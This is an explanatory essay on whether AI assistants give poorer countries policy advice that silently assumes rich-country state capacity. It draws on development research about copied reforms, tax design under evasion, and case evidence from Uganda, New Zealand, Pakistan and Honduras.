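# Do language models give policy advice that assumes rich-country institutional capacity?

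## What does it mean for policy advice to assume a capable state?

A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text. An assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a language model trained further to answer users. Officials, aid workers and citizens in low- and middle-income countries can now ask an assistant how to reform a tax system, a school system or a regulator. Much of the written advice on these reforms describes what well-run governments do. Many governments lack the staff, records or courts to do the same, so a well-informed answer can still be of little use to the person who asked.

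In an invented case, a revenue authority has 40 auditors, firms file their returns on paper, and tax disputes take years to pass through the courts. An official there asks an AI assistant how the country could raise more tax revenue, but doesn't mention these conditions. The assistant lists five measures familiar to tax specialists, each with requirements that it doesn't mention.

| Measure | Staff | Data | Courts | Political backing |
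|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value added tax with electronic invoices | Officers who check claims and pay refunds | Invoices from most firms in one digital format | Judges who punish false invoices | A parliament that passes the tax, a treasury that releases refunds |
| Risk-based audits | Analysts who score returns, auditors who can read company accounts | Several years of returns in digital form | Appeals that end while the firm still has the money | Leaders who accept an audit of a well-connected firm |
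| Taxpayer database with links to bank records | Database engineers, security staff | One identifier per taxpayer, common to banks and registries | Judges who settle disputes over bank secrecy | A law that opens accounts, and banks that obey it |
| Specialised tax tribunal | Members and clerks who know tax law | Complete case files | A higher court that does not reopen every ruling | Judges who give up cases, a budget that lasts |
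| Higher registration threshold | No new specialists | A rough turnover figure for each firm | Few new disputes | A minister who accepts some lost revenue |

A short recommendation can require a lot of administrative work, as the value added tax shows. A firm charges the tax on its sales, subtracts the tax it has paid on its purchases, and sends the difference to the tax authority. If the firm has paid more tax than it charged, as exporters often have, the authority owes it a refund, and officers must distinguish genuine claims from fraudulent ones. Electronic invoices help because a computer can match the seller's record with the buyer's, but both firms must file electronically, and firms in this country file on paper.

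Paper records also make it hard to choose audits by risk. Officers can do a crude version by pulling the files of firms that file late or report a sudden fall in sales, but a statistical score needs years of returns in digital form. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), which deals with AI in developing countries, lists risk scores for tax audits among the projects that suit agencies with established data systems. For agencies that still work partly on paper, it recommends only targeted pilots of such projects.

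Linking the taxpayer database to the banks requires still more capacity. According to the World Bank, institutions need common identifiers, software that connects their systems, and standing agreements on who may share what before they can exchange data. Agencies often keep their records separate because their legal mandates are unclear or they distrust each other. The records may not be ready to link, either. In one survey of Latin America and the Caribbean, two-thirds of the experts said their governments' information systems were only partly digital.

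Only raising the registration threshold, the yearly turnover above which a firm must register, reduces the authority's work. Suppose that 20,000 firms are registered, an audit takes ten working days, and an auditor has 220 such days a year. The authority's 40 auditors can then audit 880 firms a year, or 4.4% of the register. If a higher threshold leaves 4,000 firms on the register, the same 880 audits cover 22% of them. Suppose instead that setting up each of the other four measures temporarily occupies five experienced auditors. The remaining 20 auditors can cover only 2.2% of the original register. The authority could start raising the threshold with its existing staff, although the state would lose the tax that small firms paid and some larger firms would understate their sales to stay below the threshold.

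A *capacity assumption* is an unstated condition that the state must meet for a recommendation to work. The omission matters because, if the answer had listed digital returns as a requirement for risk scores, the official could have checked for them and ruled out the measure. An assumption does no harm where it is true. In France, tax officials used AI on aerial photographs to find undeclared swimming pools and recovered about €10 million in property taxes, the World Bank reports. Collecting the taxes presumably also required a property register, a billing system and owners who expected to have to pay, but a French official has no reason to think about any of these.

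### State capacity

*State capacity*, sometimes called state capability, is a government's ability to carry out its decisions through its staff, data, money, courts and authority. A *low-capacity state* is a country, or a single agency within it, that cannot reliably carry out the task in question. Capacity depends on the task. For example, a government that collects customs duty well at its one port may be unable to collect income tax from shopkeepers.

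Researchers measure state capacity indirectly. Economists often use tax revenue as a share of national income, reasoning that a state cannot tax people widely without registers, inspectors and a believable threat of enforcement. The Worldwide Governance Indicators, a World Bank dataset, include a score for "government effectiveness" that combines survey answers with expert ratings. Other measures count inputs, such as trained staff or working computer systems. All these measures can mislead. A country with oil may tax little because it needs little tax revenue, expert ratings can reflect a country's reputation, and an office may own a computer system that its staff ignore.

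A single national score also averages over agencies that differ greatly, and this defect matters more to someone giving advice. Kenya's judiciary runs a system that assigns more than 10,000 cases a year to over 1,500 mediators, with court officers making the final decision, the World Bank reports. The Bank's *How are governments using AI?*, a September 2026 account of a survey of governments in 60 economies, reports that the government of the Democratic Republic of Congo uses an AI system to help mark state examinations. Neither case proves that the system works well or that the rest of the state is strong, but a country's average would not have led anyone to expect them. Offices within one agency differ too. Some staff enter every case in the computer, while others keep a parallel paper file or fill in half the form. For this reason, the Bank's scheme for deciding what kind of AI project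 to attempt grades the agency and does not consider the country's income. The official with 40 auditors would need advice specific to the agency or to a smaller unit within it.

### Wrong facts, foreign values and unworkable steps

Advice to a poorer country can fail in different ways, which critics of AI tend to conflate. It may get facts about the country wrong, for example by citing a tax rate that parliament changed two years ago. Researchers working for the World Bank tested four leading language models on citizens' questions about 20 public services in 166 countries. The models' answers scored 0.2 to 0.4 points higher for countries where English is the main official language, after the researchers controlled for income and other measures of government readiness. The Bank suggests that the mix of languages in the training text may explain the gap.

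Advice may also rest on values that people in the country do not share. An answer might treat zakat, the alms that Islam requires, as a tax loophole to close, even though many taxpayers consider it more binding than tax. The International Growth Centre, a research organisation that advises governments, warns in *From promise to practice* that the main training text heavily reflects North American and European norms, so models default to Western norms and categories.

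The five-measure answer need not contain either fault. Every statement in it could be true, and the official could share all its goals, but the authority would still be unable to carry out most of it. An official can correct a wrong tax rate by looking it up, and a survey can show what citizens value. To find an unworkable step, someone has to compare the recommendation with what a particular office can do on an ordinary day, much of which only its staff know. If the government acted on the answer, the country might get a tribunal with a building and a seal but few decided cases. Development researchers call this isomorphic mimicry, meaning that an institution has the outward form of a working one without its function.

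### How an assistant is made, and what it has to go on

Developers make an assistant in two main stages. In the first, they train a language model on an enormous quantity of text. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the one that came next more probable. After enough training, the model can continue almost any kind of document, including a memo on tax reform. The second stage includes *preference training*, in which human or AI raters compare answers to the same question and developers adjust the model towards the kind of answer the raters prefer.

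Neither stage provides information about the particular person who later asks a question. The assistant has only the conversation and any instructions from the company running the service. Some services also supply notes from earlier conversations, the user's uploaded files, or web search results. The language of a question or a place name in it may point to a country. Nothing in the official's question points to 40 auditors and a room full of paper, though the assistant could have asked, and the official could have said so in one sentence. Researchers can test how much such a sentence changes the answer.

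A web search can supply missing information only where governments publish it. Malaysia is an upper-middle-income country with a fairly strong administration, yet its government bodies leave more than 54% of service data unpublished, according to The Star's *Malaysia's civil servants more productive with AI* (2025). The average for Southeast Asia is nearly 65%. In the World Bank's test of public-service questions, a country's score on the United Nations index of online government strongly predicted how well the models answered questions about it. The test covered matters such as renewing an identity card, so it cannot show how models advise on reform, but it suggests that they have the least information about places where the state is weakest online.

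### What governments use assistants for

Public servants commonly use AI, including in some middle-income countries. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed figures, from a March 2025 survey of 3,362 public sector workers, including 845 in South Africa. In South Africa, 84% had used generative AI (which produces text or images) at work, compared with 55% in Britain, and half of the South African users did so daily. The true South African share is probably lower, because respondents came from an online panel and 52% of the South Africans were under 30. Only about 5% of the South Africans, some 40 people, worked in legislation and governance.

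Public First's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026) similarly reports that 74% of 3,335 public servants surveyed in ten countries, including India, Brazil and South Africa, use AI. Google sponsored the project, and none of the ten countries is low-income.

The best source for poorer countries is the World Bank's survey of governments, which describes informal use. Individual public servants doing ad hoc tasks, such as searching for information or summarising a document, account for 44% of governments' internal AI use, and the pattern is stronger in lower-income economies. None of the 12 low-income governments in the sample had an organisation-wide licence for generative AI, while a third of the lower-middle-income ones did. Across the two groups, 17%, or about four governments, had formal guidelines for staff. These governments' public contracts are mostly for predictive software,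 used for instance for early warning or the analysis of satellite images. An official who consults an assistant about tax policy is therefore probably using a personal account, which leaves the government with no record of the question or the answer.

None of this shows how often officials ask an assistant what policy to adopt. In the survey by Esnaashari and colleagues, the most common uses across all regions were emails, documents and reports. Requests for advice could have been counted under "writing reports" or "searching for information", and the figures do not list them separately. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) divides the help that models can give policymakers into collection, interpretation, synthesis and drafting, and rates models most capable at drafting. But a first draft of a reform plan contains recommendations even if nobody asked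 for advice.

Senior officials may be open to using AI more in policymaking. In a randomised trial in Pakistan, which the World Bank cites, training deputy ministers in AI increased their support for such use, and their untrained subordinates also became more favourable. The trial's reported results do not include the quality of any policy.

The other examples are mostly single cases, and many involve work related to policy advice rather than advice itself. With Zambia's statistics agency, the IGC tested GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, on sorting survey answers into job and industry codes. It beat human coders on industries and broad occupations, and could save about 130 working days a year. *Exploring the Potential of AI to Usher in a New Governance Paradigm*, a chapter on Asia and the Pacific by Aneja, Gupta and John, describes Kunji, a chatbot that finds policy documents for local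 officials in India. They call the chapter "partial and speculative" because the region has so few documented examples. The World Bank's *AI Use in Public Services* lists Albania's system for bringing its laws into line with those of the European Union as fully implemented. The World Bank's ImpactAI is closer to advice because it summarises evaluations of past programmes and compares interventions, so that officials can decide where to spend. Evidence on results is stronger in other fields. The Center for Global Development's *Why AI Is Eating the Policy World* reviews what AI has achieved in poorer countries, and the studies it cites cover teaching, clinics and advice to farmers.

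In the best-known case of a model's output reaching a national policy, South Africa published a draft AI policy in April 2026 and withdrew it barely two weeks later, after it emerged that at least 10% of its academic references were fictitious, as DLA Piper's *Withdrawal of South Africa draft AI policy* (2026) recounts. The responsible minister, Solly Malatsi, said unverified AI citations were the "most plausible explanation", Reuters reported. *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (Schutters, 2026) reports that he has since promised a new draft by March 2027. The episode shows that text from a model can pass through a ministry unchecked, but not whether a model also shaped the draft's proposals. The fictitious references were discovered because readers can check whether a cited article exists. That check would not have caught a proposal that the ministry lacked the staff to carry out.

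## Why do reforms copied from rich countries often fail?

Ministries adopted reforms they couldn't carry out long before AI assistants existed. In the Solomon Islands, after several years of violence in the early 2000s, an international mission to restore security and justice built a modern jail and courthouse for millions of dollars. Officials used the courthouse twice in its first year, as Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews recount in *Looking Like a State* (2012). The jail held only a few inmates, magistrates rarely visited, and a backlog of 800 cases kept growing.

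The same paper describes two less visible failures. In 1996, researchers visiting rural schools in several Indian states found 48% of teachers absent. The national government responded in 2001 with a programme that paid for more teachers, more training and better buildings. When researchers returned in 2008, enrolment had risen and many buildings had improved, but preliminary figures still put teacher absence at 48%. Separate national tests found no systematic gain in basic reading or arithmetic.

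Mozambique rewrote its public finance laws after its civil war and installed an advanced information system. On the main assessment donors use, its public finance system scored higher than those of all other African countries except South Africa and Mauritius. But it averaged a B on the measures a government can satisfy by adopting a law or procedure, and a C on those that require someone to use it. Ministry officials said nobody had asked them what kind of system they needed, and that the new one required management skills they didn't have.

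The authors chose these cases because they knew them well, so we can't tell from them how common such failures are. The Indian programme did achieve something, since more children went to school. But in all three cases, the part an outsider could see improved much more than the part that depended on thousands of people doing their jobs.

### Isomorphic mimicry

An edible butterfly that looks like a foul-tasting species gains protection from birds without producing the poison. Biologists call this isomorphic mimicry. In *Of institutions and butterflies* (2013), Philipp Krause of the Overseas Development Institute, a British think tank, traces how the idea reached development policy through a 1983 article by the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell about why organisations in the same field look so alike. DiMaggio and Powell thought that organisations now copied each other for reasons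 other than competition. The usual explanation was that competition forced them all to adopt the most efficient structure, but DiMaggio and Powell thought this process had largely run its course.

DiMaggio and Powell (1983) distinguished coercive, mimetic and normative pressures that make organisations adopt similar structures. Under coercive pressure, an organisation adopts a structure because someone it depends on demands it. Under mimetic pressure, it doesn't know what to do and copies an organisation that seems successful. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members learn the same idea of a proper organisation and take it from job to job. A finance ministry might adopt a three-year budget without evidence that it would help, because a lender insists, because a neighbour's seems to work, or because its economists all studied from the same textbooks.

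Pritchett and colleagues use the idea to explain how governments and their funders can keep reforming for decades with little result. Every public agency needs the support of the people who control its money and powers. It can earn that support through results, such as children who can read, or by showing that its laws and structure follow a model that experts approve of. Results in schools and courts come slowly, and head office can't easily observe them. A funder that has to report on its spending each year therefore tends to count laws passed, officials trained and systems installed, and agencies respond by providing these.

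Once an agency has adopted the approved model, the people involved have little reason to find out whether it works. The funder can report a completed reform, and the agency has its money. Managers take more risk by trying something unfamiliar than by following the model, and front-line staff learn that following procedure is safer than solving a problem. The result is called a *capability trap*, in which reform continues but state capacity hardly grows.

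The failure does come to light eventually, often through a scandal or a survey. The usual responses then seem sensible, but each leaves the incentives unchanged:

- The government passes a better law, which may be just as hard to enforce.
- It trains staff, which helps only if lack of skill was the obstacle.
- A donor sets up a separate unit for its own project. The unit often works, but it uses too many scarce people and too much money for the government to extend it to the whole country.
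- Funders put more money into the same structure, because that structure works in Denmark.

Another option is to limit the policy to what the agency can do, but Pritchett and colleagues observe that professionals find this unattractive and prefer to recommend something modern.

Some evidence suggests that governments have copied budget reforms with little regard to need. Matt Andrews, one of the three authors, surveyed the public finance reforms of 31 African governments. Most were introducing, often all at once, multi-year spending plans, budgets tied to performance, and budgets that fix total spending before dividing it up. Rich countries differ widely in whether and how they use these methods, so Krause finds it inconceivable that analyzing each country's needs would have produced nearly the same list everywhere. Oxfam's *The Limits of Institutional Reform in Development*, a review of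 Andrews's 2013 book, summarizes his argument that reform happens mainly where outsiders can see it and where a small group of champions can push it through. UNU-WIDER's *The Development Process*, a brief from a United Nations research institute, points out that aid conditions can also discourage experiments.

Pritchett and colleagues apply this argument mainly to work that requires many staff to use their own judgement in dealing with the public, as teachers, judges and tax inspectors do. They say that countries should copy vaccines freely, and that there are a limited number of ways to stop hyperinflation. By that standard, the official in the earlier example could copy another country's registration threshold more safely than its audit department. Different structures can also work equally well. The Netherlands funds pupils to attend a wide range of schools of their choice, while in other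 rich countries a ministry runs most schools, and Dutch pupils score at or slightly above the average for rich countries.

### Premature load bearing

A government can also fail while sincerely trying to make a reform work, if it adopts mechanisms it lacks the capacity to run. In *Building State Capability*, Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock (2017) call this *premature load bearing*, which means giving a weak organisation tasks beyond its strength, so that it fails and learns less.

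Suppose the revenue authority with 40 auditors introduces its value added tax and receives 600 refund claims a month, of which its officers can check 200 properly. If they insist on proper checks, the backlog grows by 400 claims a month and reaches 4,800 after a year, by which time exporters who are short of cash are lobbying against the tax. If the officers pay without checking, dishonest firms soon find out. If they check every claim briefly, they miss much of the fraud and still annoy honest firms. Had the authority started with its largest exporters, it could have checked their claims, learned what a false one looks like and then taken on more firms. Instead, it gets little of that experience and loses the goodwill of taxpayers.

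Pritchett and colleagues similarly argue that unrealistic demands undermine local learning, people's belief that the change is legitimate, and the support of important political groups. The Mozambican officials' complaint about missing management skills fits this account at least as well as it fits mimicry. The two problems often occur together. A government that copies an organisation from a richer country tends to copy its workload too, and staff who can't handle that workload may only be able to make the organisation look as if it works.

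### How long would weak states take to catch up?

To show how slowly state capacity has grown, Pritchett and colleagues calculated how long weak states would need to reach Singapore's level at their past rate of progress. They put each measure of capacity on a scale where Somalia, the lowest, scores 1 and Singapore scores 10. They then assumed that every country had started from 1 at independence. Myanmar scored 2.5 on the World Bank's measure of government effectiveness in 2008, 60 years after independence, so it had gained 1.5 points at 0.025 a year. It had 7.5 points still to go, which would take 300 years. In general, for a country with score *s* that has been independent for *A* years:

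years to reach Singapore = *A* × (10 − *s*) ÷ (*s* − 1)

The authors repeated the calculation with two other ratings. One measures how efficiently governments use resources, and the other how far public services have deteriorated. The results in years, with slight differences due to rounding, include these:

| Countries | Government effectiveness | Resource efficiency | Public services | Average |
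|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 15 | 325 | 488 | 1,204 | 672 |
| Next 15 or so | 140 | 181 | 305 | 209 |
| Haiti | 640 | 583 | 4,080 | 1,768 |
| Myanmar | 302 | 750 | 500 | 517 |
| Sierra Leone | 124 | 134 | 282 | 180 |

Starting every country at 1 makes the estimates generous, because a country that had some capacity at independence has gained less since. But the exact figures are not very reliable. A country's result depends only on its age and its score in a single year, so the lowest-scoring countries will always appear to improve slowly. The formula is also very sensitive near the bottom of the scale. A country independent for 60 years would need 5,340 years with a score of 1.1 but 2,640 with a score of 1.2, and expert ratings are not precise enough to tell those scores apart. A country's average rate of improvement in the past also doesn't predict its future rate.

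Expert ratings repeated between 1985 and 2009 are better evidence of stagnation because they show change directly. The median country made no progress on bureaucratic quality or corruption, and nearly all of the 30 countries with the worst bureaucracies had got worse. But a few had improved quickly, and Tanzania and Romania were on course to reach Singapore's level in 72 years. The bureaucracy ratings move in large steps, so they could miss gradual improvement. Together, the figures make it hard to believe that most weak states would catch up within a few decades. They don't show that copied reforms caused the stagnation, because they don't compare countries that copied more with countries that copied less.

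### Law and practice in Uganda

Uganda has been reforming its government since the late 1980s and was among the first African countries to try many of the standard measures. The think tank Global Integrity (2011) scored Uganda's anti-corruption system separately on law and practice. Uganda scored 98 out of 100 for its laws, compared with 90 for the United States and 84 for Kenya, but 51 for practice. *Overcoming the limits of institutional reform in Uganda* (Andrews and Bategeka, 2013) reports that Uganda received full marks on 95% of the questions about law and 11% of those about practice.

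The scorecard's comments show how such a gap can arise. Ugandan law requires organisations that campaign against corruption to renew their licences every year and disclose who funds them. Officials don't strictly enforce the rule, and many of the organisations have no licence at all.

Almost any country would show some gap, because the two kinds of question are scored differently. Questions about law are answered yes or no, so a country can earn full marks just by having a statute. Many questions about practice are scored from 0 to 100, and the top mark can be hard to earn. On one of them, campaigning organisations must be "an essential component of the political process". Comparing countries partly corrects for this, and Uganda's gap of 47 points was still much wider than Kenya's 30. According to Global Integrity, Uganda already had the widest gap of any country in its 2009 report. Ghana's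 anti-corruption law also earned full marks that year, but its enforcement was much stronger than Uganda's, so good laws don't have to go unenforced.

Andrews and Bategeka found smaller gaps in other parts of the government, using assessments by other organisations.

| Area | On paper | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-corruption | 98% | 51% |
| Public finance | 70% for laws and procedures | 50% for their use |
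| Budget transparency | 73% for preparing the budget | 48% for carrying it out |
| Public procurement | 98% for laws and rules | 66% for capacity, operations and transparency |

Procurement, the state's buying of goods and works, provides some of the clearest evidence because the regulator checked actual contracts. In 2011/12, only 17% had complete records, fewer than 1% stayed within budget, and about 29% finished on time. The law also lets firms challenge an unfair award, which earns full marks on a scorecard, but the regulator received only about 30 complaints a year, possibly because firms feared losing future contracts. The procedure assumed that firms could complain about the state without suffering for it, which is a capacity assumption of the kind described earlier.

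The police had to enforce the anti-corruption laws, but surveys rated them among the most corrupt bodies in the country. A national fraud squad, created in 1996, lacked equipment. Political will was also lacking. The revenue authority scored nine out of nine for formal autonomy, yet political leaders still influenced it and, many observers believed, pressed it to grant tax exemptions. Unwilling ministers and untrained clerks can produce the same gap between law and practice, and the scores can't show which is the cause.

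Some of Uganda's reforms did produce results. Tax revenue rose from about 7% of national income in the late 1980s to about 11% in 1998, after the government created the revenue authority, and Andrews and Bategeka call this one of the most impressive increases in the world at the time. Revenue then stayed between 11% and 13% for most of the following years. Over two-thirds of the World Bank's evaluated projects on administration, budgets, taxes and local government in Uganda earned a satisfactory rating. After further scandals, the International Monetary Fund recommended tougher legal penalties and a single treasury account, which Andrews and Bategeka considered more reforms of the same kind. They suggested problem-driven iterative adaptation, a method that starts with a local problem and works on it in small, tested steps.

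### New Zealand's contracts

In the late 1980s New Zealand began running its government partly by contract. Department heads agreed with ministers on what services they would deliver, and in return gained much more freedom over hiring and spending. Other governments admired the results, and developing countries became interested in the model because it promised large efficiency gains. Schick (1998), in *Why Most Developing Countries Should Not Try New Zealand's Reforms*, considered the model risky for countries with largely informal markets, and recommended that they first strengthen rule-based government and lay the basis for robust markets.

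A government department can safely replace rules about hiring with a contract about results only if somebody measures the results and the minister is willing to dismiss a head who fails. Neither condition is likely to hold in a country where people do business through personal ties and seldom enforce written contracts, so a department head freed from the hiring rules may hire relatives. New Zealand relaxed its rules after they had been in force for decades and officials had long been used to following them. A government that skips that stage gives its officials the same freedom before they have formed the habit of following rules.

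Uganda later tried something similar. Andrews and Bategeka report that by the end of 2010, all its senior officials and hospital directors and 92% of its head teachers had performance contracts. Yet the government did not assess 56% of the performance targets in its national development plan. We would expect this kind of outcome if Schick is right, but one country without a comparison can't confirm his argument.

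Schick's conclusion is about the order of reforms, and it does not rule out learning from New Zealand. In *Public Sector Reform in New Zealand and Its Relevance to Developing Countries*, published in the same journal issue, Bale and Dale (1998) rejected both uncritical copying and the view that New Zealand is too unusual to offer lessons to other countries.

### Transplanted legal systems

The record of copying is much longer in law, because most countries took their formal legal systems from Europe during the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard (2001), in *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect*, tested whether the way a country received its law affects how well the law works today. Their sample covered 49 non-socialist countries. Ten, including England, France and the United States, had developed their own legal systems, and the other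 39 had received theirs from abroad.

The paper divides these 39 countries by receptivity, which it defines as a country's ability to give meaning to the imported law. A country counts as receptive if it adapted the law to local conditions or if its people already knew the law's basic principles. By this test, 11 countries were receptive and 28 were not. Japan was receptive because it adapted what it borrowed. It studied foreign codes for years, drafted its civil code on French lines, switched to a mainly German model, and left room for local custom. Australia was receptive because settlers had brought English law with them and already knew it. Colombia was unreceptive. It copied Spain's commercial code of 1829 almost blindly, and the few changes its lawmakers made showed little understanding of how they would affect business.

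Berkowitz and colleagues measured how well the law worked by combining five ratings from 1980 to 1995 into an index of "legality". The ratings covered the efficiency of the courts, the rule of law, corruption, the risk that a government would seize property, and the risk that it would break contracts. They then compared countries, controlling for legal family and membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Unreceptive countries scored 3.0 points lower than countries with home-grown law, a large difference of 0.7 standard deviations. Receptive countries scored about the same as those with home-grown law. Receiving French rather than English law made a smaller difference of about 0.5 standard deviations.

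Receptive and unreceptive countries protected shareholders and lenders about equally well on paper, so worse statutes don't explain this *transplant effect*. Its estimated effect on income operated entirely through legality. Colombia's income was $1,400 per person in 1994, and a receptive transplant would have raised it to an estimated $3,785 or so.

The estimate for Colombia is the weakest part of the study, because it assumes that nothing else about the country's history explains both its law and its income. The data also contain few pairs of countries that were alike in wealth but different in receptivity, since only four of the 28 unreceptive countries belonged to the OECD, compared with 18 of the other 21. Australia, Canada and New Zealand count as receptive because of their settlers, who brought money and schooling as well as a knowledge of English law. The evidence that adaptation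 helps comes from just six countries, two of which were familiar with the law anyway.

Several countries have succeeded despite a poor fit at the start. Berkowitz and colleagues classify Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan as unreceptive, because colonial rulers imposed the law on people who didn't know it. All four later became rich, with effective governments. Pritchett and colleagues even use Singapore as the standard of high capacity in their calculation. Berkowitz and colleagues don't explain how the four overcame the poor fit.

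### Is it mimicry or slow reform?

Krause accepts that donors shouldn't urge the same best practices on every government, but he disputes that copying is bad for the governments themselves. In the late nineteenth century, Japan took its postal system from Britain, its police from France and its army from Prussia, and all three worked well. Swedish officials in the 1990s reformed their budget system because they disliked finding their country near Italy in a European index. Chile drew on international ideas about performance management, and Mexico then borrowed from Chile. Since nobody knows exactly why an institution works, imitating a country that does well is a reasonable start. The government then has to do the harder work itself, such as overcoming resistance in the ministries and staffing treasury offices outside the capital.

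A government can have good reason to copy a law it doesn't intend to use. If passing the law brings debt relief and cheap loans, that may be easier than raising taxes. The government gets what it wanted, although the donor doesn't get a working reform. Citizens, however, may still have to pay bribes that the new law forbids officials to take.

Krause agrees with Pritchett and colleagues about states too fragmented to pursue any common purpose. In such states, foreign advisers may propose and plan a reform, then carry it out with foreign money. Krause calls this "institutional ventriloquism". In a study of eight countries recovering from conflict, seven tried to introduce multi-year budgets and only one succeeded. Many of their budget officials were still struggling to produce a credible one-year budget.

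In Devpolicy's *Isomorphic mimicry* (2011), Terence Wood, who had worked for New Zealand's aid programme, made a different objection to an earlier version of the argument. He thought that governance ratings gave too gloomy a picture, because health and education had improved even in most of the poorest countries. A health ministry that is a poor copy of a European one may still get children vaccinated. Pritchett and colleagues acknowledge that life expectancy and schooling have risen at unprecedented rates in many poor countries, but their subject is state capacity, which can stagnate while people's lives improve. Still, if lives can improve that much under weak administration, a copied institution may be worth having even when it performs badly.

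A slow reform also begins with a gap between law and practice, so a single score isn't enough to distinguish it from mimicry. Repeated measurements can help, because practice under a slow reform should move towards the law as staff gain experience. In Ugandan procurement, practice moved further from the law. The share of contracts with complete records fell from 32% in 2008/09 to 17% in 2011/12, and the average time for open domestic bidding rose from 162 days to 334, against a target of 132. This is evidence that the reform wasn't just slow, but three years is short, and overload could produce the same decline as mimicry. The Indian figures cover 12 years and show no change in teacher absence.

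How officials treat a copied institution also helps show whether they want it to work. Those who do tend to adapt it, as the Japanese did with their legal codes, and to give it staff and money when no donor is watching. If a court improves only on the indicators in its loan agreement, the improvement is probably for show. A government could test whether the problem is pretence or overload by reducing the workload. Sincere but overloaded staff should do better with fewer cases, while staff who were only keeping up appearances would have little reason to change.

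Any of these tests would be stronger with a comparison group, since practice might have got even worse without the reform. Agencies that adopt a reform later can serve as a comparison for those that adopt it early, provided funders didn't start with the most promising ones. Researchers can randomly assign narrower reforms, such as a new way of collecting a tax or paying teachers, but they can't randomly assign a country's legal system.

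## How does the right policy change with what a state can do?

When a state is weak, a policy that economists advise against in rich countries is sometimes the better choice. An adviser who knows that a government is weak may still recommend the standard reform, with more training and a longer timetable. That makes sense if weak capacity makes every policy work less well without changing how the policies rank. Some of the best evidence on whether the ranking changes comes from randomised trials of taxes, teacher contracts and pollution rules.

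### Taxing sales instead of profits

Economists have long advised governments to tax a firm's profit rather than its turnover, the total value of its sales. A firm that pays a quarter of its profit in tax will still accept any order that earns more than it costs, because it keeps three-quarters of the difference. A firm taxed on turnover owes tax even on an order that barely covers its costs, so it turns down some worthwhile orders. In 1971 Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved a general version of this argument and concluded that taxes may distort what people buy but shouldn't distort how firms produce it. This rules out taxes on turnover, trade, and the goods firms buy from each other to use in production.

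Their proof assumes that the government collects every tax in full and at no cost. Pakistan collects 13% of its national income in tax, compared with 38% in Britain, and fewer than 30,000 of its companies file a return. In 2015 Michael Best and four co-authors worked out how a government in that position should tax firms, a study they summarise in Microeconomic Insights' *Designing tax policy in high-evasion economies*. In this kind of model, the government chooses both the tax rate and how much of its costs a firm may deduct:

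tax = *t* × (*y* − *m* × *c*)

Here *t* is the tax rate, *y* is the sales value of the firm's output, *c* is the costs it reports, and *m* is the share of those costs that it may deduct. The part in brackets is the *tax base*, the amount to which the rate applies. The firm pays tax on its profit if *m* is 1, on its turnover if *m* is 0, and on a mixture of the two if *m* is in between.

*Corporate Taxation and Evasion Responses* (Lobel, Scot and Zúniga, 2022) uses a version of this model to show how a firm behaves when it can overstate its costs. Cheating brings expenses, such as keeping a second set of accounts or avoiding deals that would reveal the true costs, and these expenses rise with the amount overstated. The firm therefore overstates its costs until the expense of hiding one more invented dollar equals the tax that dollar saves, *t* × *m*. A larger deductible share makes cheating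 more rewarding.

The firm also decides how much to produce. It expands until making another dollar's worth of goods costs 1 − *e*, where

*e* = *t*(1 − *m*) ÷ (1 − *tm*)

With full deduction, *e* is zero and the firm makes everything worth making. This would be the best policy if firms reported honestly. But suppose they cheat, the tax rate is 25%, and the government lowers the deductible share of costs from 100% to 95%. Then *e* rises to about 1.6%, so the firm gives up only sales that would have earned it less than 1.6 cents on the dollar, and society loses very little. An invented dollar of costs now saves 23.75 cents in tax instead of 25, so firms invent fewer of them. The government also collects more from each firm, so it could lower the rate.

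A small step away from full deduction therefore gains more than it loses whenever firms overstate their costs. Each further step loses more production than the last, because the total loss grows roughly with the square of *e*. How far the state should go depends on how easily firms can cheat, and therefore on how well it can catch them.

An invented example shows the effect on revenue. A firm has a turnover of 100 and true costs of 80, but reports costs of 98. A 25% profit tax should raise 5 but raises only 0.5. A 1% turnover tax raises 1, whatever costs the firm reports. If better audits forced the firm to report costs of 95, the profit tax would raise 1.25, more than the turnover tax. At these rates, the two taxes raise the same amount when the firm hides 80% of its profit.

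The turnover tax has costs that don't appear in this comparison. The firm would refuse an order worth 10 that cost 9.95 to fill, because the tax of 0.10 is larger than the profit of 0.05. A wholesaler with sales of 100 and true costs of 99 would pay its entire profit in tax. The tax also accumulates along a supply chain, since the miller, the baker and the shop each pay it on the full price of what they sell.

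### Minimum taxes in Pakistan and Honduras

Many governments compromise with a *minimum tax*. The firm calculates its tax on profit and on turnover, and pays whichever is larger. In most of the years that Best's team studied, Pakistan's rates were 35% of profit and 0.5% of turnover, which yield the same tax when profit is 1.43% of turnover. A firm gains nothing by inventing costs that push its reported profit below that point, so if firms were cheating, many should have reported profits close to 1.43% of turnover.

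The tax records of all taxpaying corporations in Pakistan from 2006 to 2010 show such a cluster. When the government raised the turnover rate to 1% in 2010, the cluster moved to the new switching point of 2.86%. New companies, which paid only 20% on profit, clustered at 2.5%. Little besides tax would explain why so many firms had those exact margins, and the turnover tax was too low to have changed their real production much. The researchers estimated that taxing turnover reduced evasion by up to 60–70% of corporate income. According to the World Bank, half of Pakistan's corporations pay the turnover tax, which provides about 60% of corporate tax revenue.

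Best's team also calculated that replacing the profit tax entirely with a turnover tax could raise revenue by up to 74% without reducing total profits. No government has tested this, and the figure depends on the model. But the direction of the result is well supported and contradicts advice that poorer countries have received for decades. The IGC calls such taxes "third-best" policies, which are inefficient in rich countries but may be efficient where enforcement is weak.

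In 2014, Honduras introduced a minimum tax for companies that declared more than 10 million lempiras in sales, about $400,000. They had to pay at least 1.5% of their sales, even if the ordinary tax, 25% of profit, came to less. Using every corporate tax return from 2011 to 2018, Lobel and colleagues found that large companies then reported profit margins about one percentage point higher. They estimate that companies taxed on profit had been overstating their costs by 13–17% of their profits. The false costs were mainly for goods and materials, which are difficult to trace. Companies didn't overstate wages or interest, which leave records with other people.

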